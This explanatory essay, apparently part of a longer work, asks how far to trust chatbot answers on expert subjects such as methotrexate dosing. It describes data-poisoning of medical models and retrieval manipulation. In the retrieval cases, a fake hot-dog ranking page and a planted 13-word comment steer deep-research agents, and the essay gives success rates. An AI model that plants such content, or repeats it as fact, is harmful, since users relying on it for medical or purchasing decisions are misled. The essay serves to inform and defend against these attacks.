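Unlearned knowledge can also come back in language models. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that compressing a model to make it cheaper to run could have a similar effect. With some unlearning methods, models retained about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before compression and 83% after it. These results suggest that a wrong dose could be absent when a model is tested and reappear in a later version. However, both studies removed information the models had learned normally, so they don't show how often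 a planted falsehood would return.

### Corrective fine-tuning

A developer can also train the model further on the correct claim. General training does not reliably remove false content. Ordinary post-training greatly weakened the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, but in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with false capitals, the false answers remained on at least 121 of 165 test prompts after further training on clean text. As described earlier, even training on the true capitals did not fully repair the decisions that depended on them.

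Alber and colleagues also tried to repair their poisoned medical models, but none of their three methods significantly reduced harmful output. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, they fine-tuned one model on 16,407 medical questions and answers, told a model to follow the best medical evidence, and added relevant abstracts from a collection of 23 million to its prompts. However, the models had only four billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions, so a modern chatbot might benefit more from the instruction and the abstracts.

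How a correction is made also affects how well it works. Some editing tools change selected parameters to replace one fact with another, such as "daily" with "weekly". When Slocum and colleagues used such a tool to implant facts, the models often learned one aspect of a fact without applying it elsewhere. Fine-tuning on varied documents worked much better, and it might work for true corrections as well. But the fine-tuned models tended to bring up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions unless the researchers marked the new documents and mixed in ordinary web pages.

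Corrections could have wider side effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on claims it has learned to reject can cause misalignment, as fine-tuning on insecure code did in GPT-4o. The researchers chose 12 facts for which a model strongly preferred the true outcome. Training that told the model to give the false outcome and never admit it was false caused misalignment. The degree differed when the training instead described a world in which the false outcome had happened.

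The paper points out that a model cannot distinguish a true update from a false one if the update contradicts what it has already learned. This would apply to a developer correcting an implanted fact, although the experiments taught false outcomes and did not test corrections. Explaining why patients take methotrexate weekly, with examples of prescriptions and overdoses, may be safer than instructing the model to answer "weekly". Whatever the method, the developer would have to test the corrected model on prescriptions and unrelated subjects as well as on the original question.

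## How far should one trust a model's answer on an expert subject?

A patient who asks a chatbot how often to take methotrexate can't inspect the training data or correct the model. She has reason to trust the answer if the model has a good record on similar questions, if it cites sources she can open, or if someone else independently confirms the answer, though each of these can mislead her.

### A record on similar questions

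In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions that specialists had reviewed. On multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the right option 90.5% of the time and the worst 57.7%. On the other questions, which asked for a written answer of the kind a client would want, no model scored above 0.45 for factual correctness on a scale from 0 to 1.

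That score measures how well an answer matches an expert's reference answer, so 0.45 doesn't mean 45% of the answers were right. The models also had no access to the web. But the models ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of question (a rank correlation of 0.94). A multiple-choice test can therefore help someone choose between models, while making all of them look more reliable than they are when they write freely.

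Any overall score is also an average that can hide low scores in particular subjects, which is why standard medical tests missed the poisoning described earlier. Tian and Rizoiu compared two versions of a model on a test of 57 subjects. The one trained on false capitals scored half a percentage point higher overall than the one with ordinary instruction training, but 16 points lower on "global facts" and 15 points lower on abstract algebra. The two versions had different kinds of training, so the false capitals may not explain those gaps.

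A test on the right subject is better, but it has to be large. If a pharmacist asks a model 100 questions about arthritis drugs and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%. And if none of her questions covers the one drug that somebody has written lies about, she won't know whether the model repeats them.

### Sources that can be opened

In the Colombian test, only about half of the laws and other legal norms the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong norms or didn't exist. A reader who looks up the citations will quickly catch the invented ones, but a real law that doesn't apply to the case is harder to spot.

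Retrieval helps because the system starts from documents that exist, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer matches them. Manrique and colleagues cite an American study in which commercial legal research tools that used retrieval, some advertised as free of hallucinations, answered incorrectly 17% to 33% of the time. In medicine, Kevin Wu and colleagues reported in Nature Communications in 2025 that the sources cited by GPT-4o with web search did not support about 30% of its individual statements.

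A patient who opens the link and finds "weekly" on the page has ruled out both problems, but she still has to find out who wrote the page.

### One false page

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never happened. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries were repeating the claim, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that his article took 20 minutes to write, and that Google's Gemini also repeated the claim but Anthropic's Claude did not.

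The trick worked with a single page partly because Germain had no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a page that called her the champion, the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because several other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which said it was false.

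Germain also found real cases that matter more, such as medical product reviews that relied on a fake study from the company selling the product. He doesn't say how common such cases are.

On 15 May 2026, Google reworded its spam policies to name attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google called the change a clarification, and PPC Land notes that it added no new rules. Google had not said how it would enforce the policy, according to Southern of Search Engine Journal. The policy applies only to Google's own search results, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT.

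Attacks like Germain's work through retrieval. If he deletes the page and search engines drop their saved copies, a chatbot can no longer retrieve the claim unless other sites have copied it. A false claim learned in training stays in the model's parameters even if the page is deleted, and the experiments with false capitals showed that later training on the truth may not repair every decision that depends on it. A user can sometimes tell which kind of error it is by asking again with web search switched off, since a false claim that then disappears probably came from a page. But a crawler may save that page while it is still online, and a developer may later train a model on it.

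### Thirteen words in a comment

Germain needed his own website, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested whether a short comment on someone else's page would be enough. They studied deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a report with citations. Related questions often led the agents to the same few pages on Reddit and other sites where anyone can write, which weakens the protection that many searches ought to offer against one bad page.

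The researchers, from Cornell Tech, ran three openly available agents on 176 questions about subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and investments. They posted nothing online. Instead, they intercepted the search results and added about 13 words, promoting an invented business or product, to the snippet from one user-editable page. The chance that a report names the invention is then

P(named) = P(page retrieved) × P(named | page retrieved)

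| Agent | Page retrieved | Named, if retrieved | Named, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

When the altered page did not come up, no report named the invention, which confirms that the effect depends entirely on retrieval.

The subject made a large difference. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the same user-written pages rarely came up more than once, probably because health authorities' websites dominate the results. Zhang and colleagues then took 460 questions from online communities that discuss substances for which there is little or no authoritative evidence. Of the resulting reports, 46 (10%) named a compound that doesn't exist.

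All three agents used the small model GPT-4o mini, and the researchers did not measure how quickly moderators would remove such comments. Nor could they run the attack on commercial agents without polluting the real web. They could count citations, and these differed widely: user-written pages made up 12.1% of those in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4% in OpenAI's. When the press covered the study in June 2026, Reddit replied that it had long fought spam and coordinated campaigns, according to Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?*

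Software that looks for unnatural text failed to catch the planted sentences because they were more fluent than genuine comments. Blocking every user-written site stopped the attack and hardly changed the reports' quality scores, but it also removes genuine expertise, as stripping comments from a corpus does.

### When several models agree

A careful user might ask three chatbots the same question. Their agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is correct if their errors are independent.

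Suppose she starts with even odds that a claim about methotrexate is true. Each model asserts the claim with a probability of 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so each assertion is four times as likely for a true claim. If the models are independent, she multiplies:

1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64

The odds are now 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If all three took the claim from one page, she has heard one assertion three times, and the odds are only 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

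Usually she won't know which of these is the case. Let s be the probability that the three models relied on one source, and 1 − s the probability that they were independent. The odds after all three agree are

[0.8s + 0.8³(1 − s)] / [0.2s + 0.2³(1 − s)]

| Probability of a shared source | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10% | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 25% | 10 to 1 | 91% |
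| 50% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

When three models agree, even a 10% chance that they share a source cuts the odds that they are right by more than two-thirds. Asking more models soon stops helping. With the same 10% chance, unanimous agreement among ten models gives odds of only about 9 to 1, worse than among three. Ten independent models that are each right 80% of the time would rarely all agree, so unanimity among ten is a sign of copying.

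### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, two wrong models chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Consulting the three best chatbots may therefore help a user less than she expects.

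Some of this agreement may be on correct answers that the test marks wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. Two models that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would both give the true answer to about 45 of those 50, and the test would count these as shared errors. They would both be wrong on only two or three of the other 950. As models improve, mistakes in the key make up a larger share of their apparent shared errors. The audits described earlier suggest this is a serious possibility, and Kim and colleagues treated the keys as correct.

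Models that have nothing else in common can also choose the same wrong answer because it is especially plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to account for this by checking how often other models choose that answer.

Forecasting avoids the problem of a faulty answer key because events determine what was correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. By the formula for averaging correlated sources, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people.

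Calculation seems to produce less overlap between models. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculation problems and reported correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between their results. Part of that correlation must come from some problems being harder for every model. A second chatbot is probably a better check on the arithmetic of a monthly prescription than on the dose itself, because both chatbots may have learned the dose from the same web pages.

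### Stated confidence

A chatbot can also say how sure it is. Researchers call a model well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, they sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate

calibration error = √[Σ (share of answers in the group) × (average confidence − accuracy)²]

For example, suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with a stated confidence of 90% and 40 with a stated confidence of 60%. If 75% of the first group and 50% of the second are correct, the model's calibration error is √(0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.10²), or about 13 percentage points.

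The errors on Humanity's Last Exam were far larger. GPT-4o answered fewer than 3% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error was close to 90 points. But the organisers had kept only questions that GPT-4o and other leading models failed, so almost any confidence would look excessive. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of obscure facts, gives a less skewed picture. When it was published in 2024, models were right more often when they stated more confidence, but they consistently overstated their accuracy. A user could reasonably trust an answer given with 95% confidence more than one given with 60%, without taking either number literally.

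Those tests used models from 2024, and newer models may be better calibrated. India TV reports that chatbots now sometimes add warnings or flag low-confidence answers. Better calibration would help with gaps in a model's knowledge, but much less if most of the training pages about a drug give the same wrong dose, because the model's confidence would come from those same pages.

The tone of an answer is an even weaker guide to whether it is correct. Manrique and colleagues found a negative correlation (−0.46) between how relevant models' answers were and how correct they were.

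### Whether people notice

Most people don't open the sources behind an AI answer. The Pew Research Center tracked the Google searches of 900 American adults in March 2025. When an AI summary appeared, people clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. Without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. Many of these searches were presumably trivial, so the figures don't show how often people check an answer about a drug.

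People also misjudge which answers are right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident without being more accurate.

A model's knowledge also does not always reach the person asking. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever source they liked. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. A model's accuracy on complete, well-written questions may therefore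 be a poor predictor of what a patient will learn from it.

### Compared with what?

None of this shows that the patient would do better without the chatbot. Human experts also make mistakes, and models do better in some tests. In a trial with 50 physicians that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic cases than physicians using their usual references. Manrique and colleagues describe a study in which sixteen American law professors rated short answers without knowing who had written them, and preferred the models' answers to those of their peers.

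Experts can be badly calibrated too. In a 2013 study by Ashley Meyer and colleagues, 118 physicians diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Experts are also sometimes fooled by false information. In 2024, Swedish researchers posted papers about an invented eye disease, "bixonimania", and several chatbots described it as real. Some scientists cited the papers, even though at least one of them included a statement that it was made up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

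How far to trust a model for a given use depends on how it compares with whatever the person would otherwise rely on, when both get the same questions, time and access to references. For someone who can phone a pharmacist, the alternative is a pharmacist with the drug's label in front of her. For someone with no doctor within reach, it may be a web search or a guess, and the chatbot could easily be the better source.

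The comparison also has to weigh errors by the harm they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 1,000 answers a physician makes 20 mistakes, one of them dangerous, and a model makes ten, three of them dangerous. If a dangerous mistake is C times as bad as a minor one, the physician's total is 19 + C and the model's is 7 + 3C, so the model is the better source only if C is below 6. It may be the better source for a question about hay fever tablets, but it would be the worse one for a question about methotrexate. For most expert subjects, nobody has published real numbers.

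An error rate per answer also does not show how many people the same mistake can reach. A physician who misremembers a dose endangers her own patients, and her colleagues may catch the mistake. If a popular model has learned the wrong dose, everyone who asks it may get the same wrong answer, and other models may give that answer too.

### When to check

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as how likely it is. If an answer is wrong with probability p, the mistake would cost c, and a check catches it with probability q, then checking saves p × q × c on average. Suppose a model gives a wrong dose once in 1,000 answers, the mistake would cost $50,000 in hospital care, and reading the official label catches it 90% of the time. Checking then saves $45 on average, which is well worth five minutes. A restaurant recommendation might be wrong much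 more often, say one time in five, but if a bad dinner costs $30 and a check catches half the mistakes, checking saves only $3 on average.

Germain's own advice is to sort questions before trusting the answer. He would rely on AI for Plato's main ideas, which countless sources describe in the same way, but not for product recommendations, recent news or local businesses. For health and money, he would always find the original source. The same approach gives different advice for different questions about methotrexate:

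| Question | Main risk | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| What is methotrexate used for? | Small, since many good sources agree | Accept the answer |
| How often do I take it? | A rare mistake could kill | Read the label or ask a pharmacist |
| Should treatment start at 7.5 or 15 mg a week? | Experts differ, and the answer may hide it | Ask for the case for each, then ask the rheumatologist |
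| Does it interact with a rarely used drug? | One wrong or planted page may decide the answer | Open every source and ask a specialist |
| Which clinic or supplement is best? | Sellers write many of the pages | Ignore rankings by anyone with something to sell |

On contested questions, a second chatbot may repeat the majority view without showing that a minority of specialists has good reasons to disagree. When a subject has few sources, the patient should count the original sources, because five pages that retell one case report count as only one source. If all the information comes from a single page, the chatbot's answer deserves about as much trust as that page's author.
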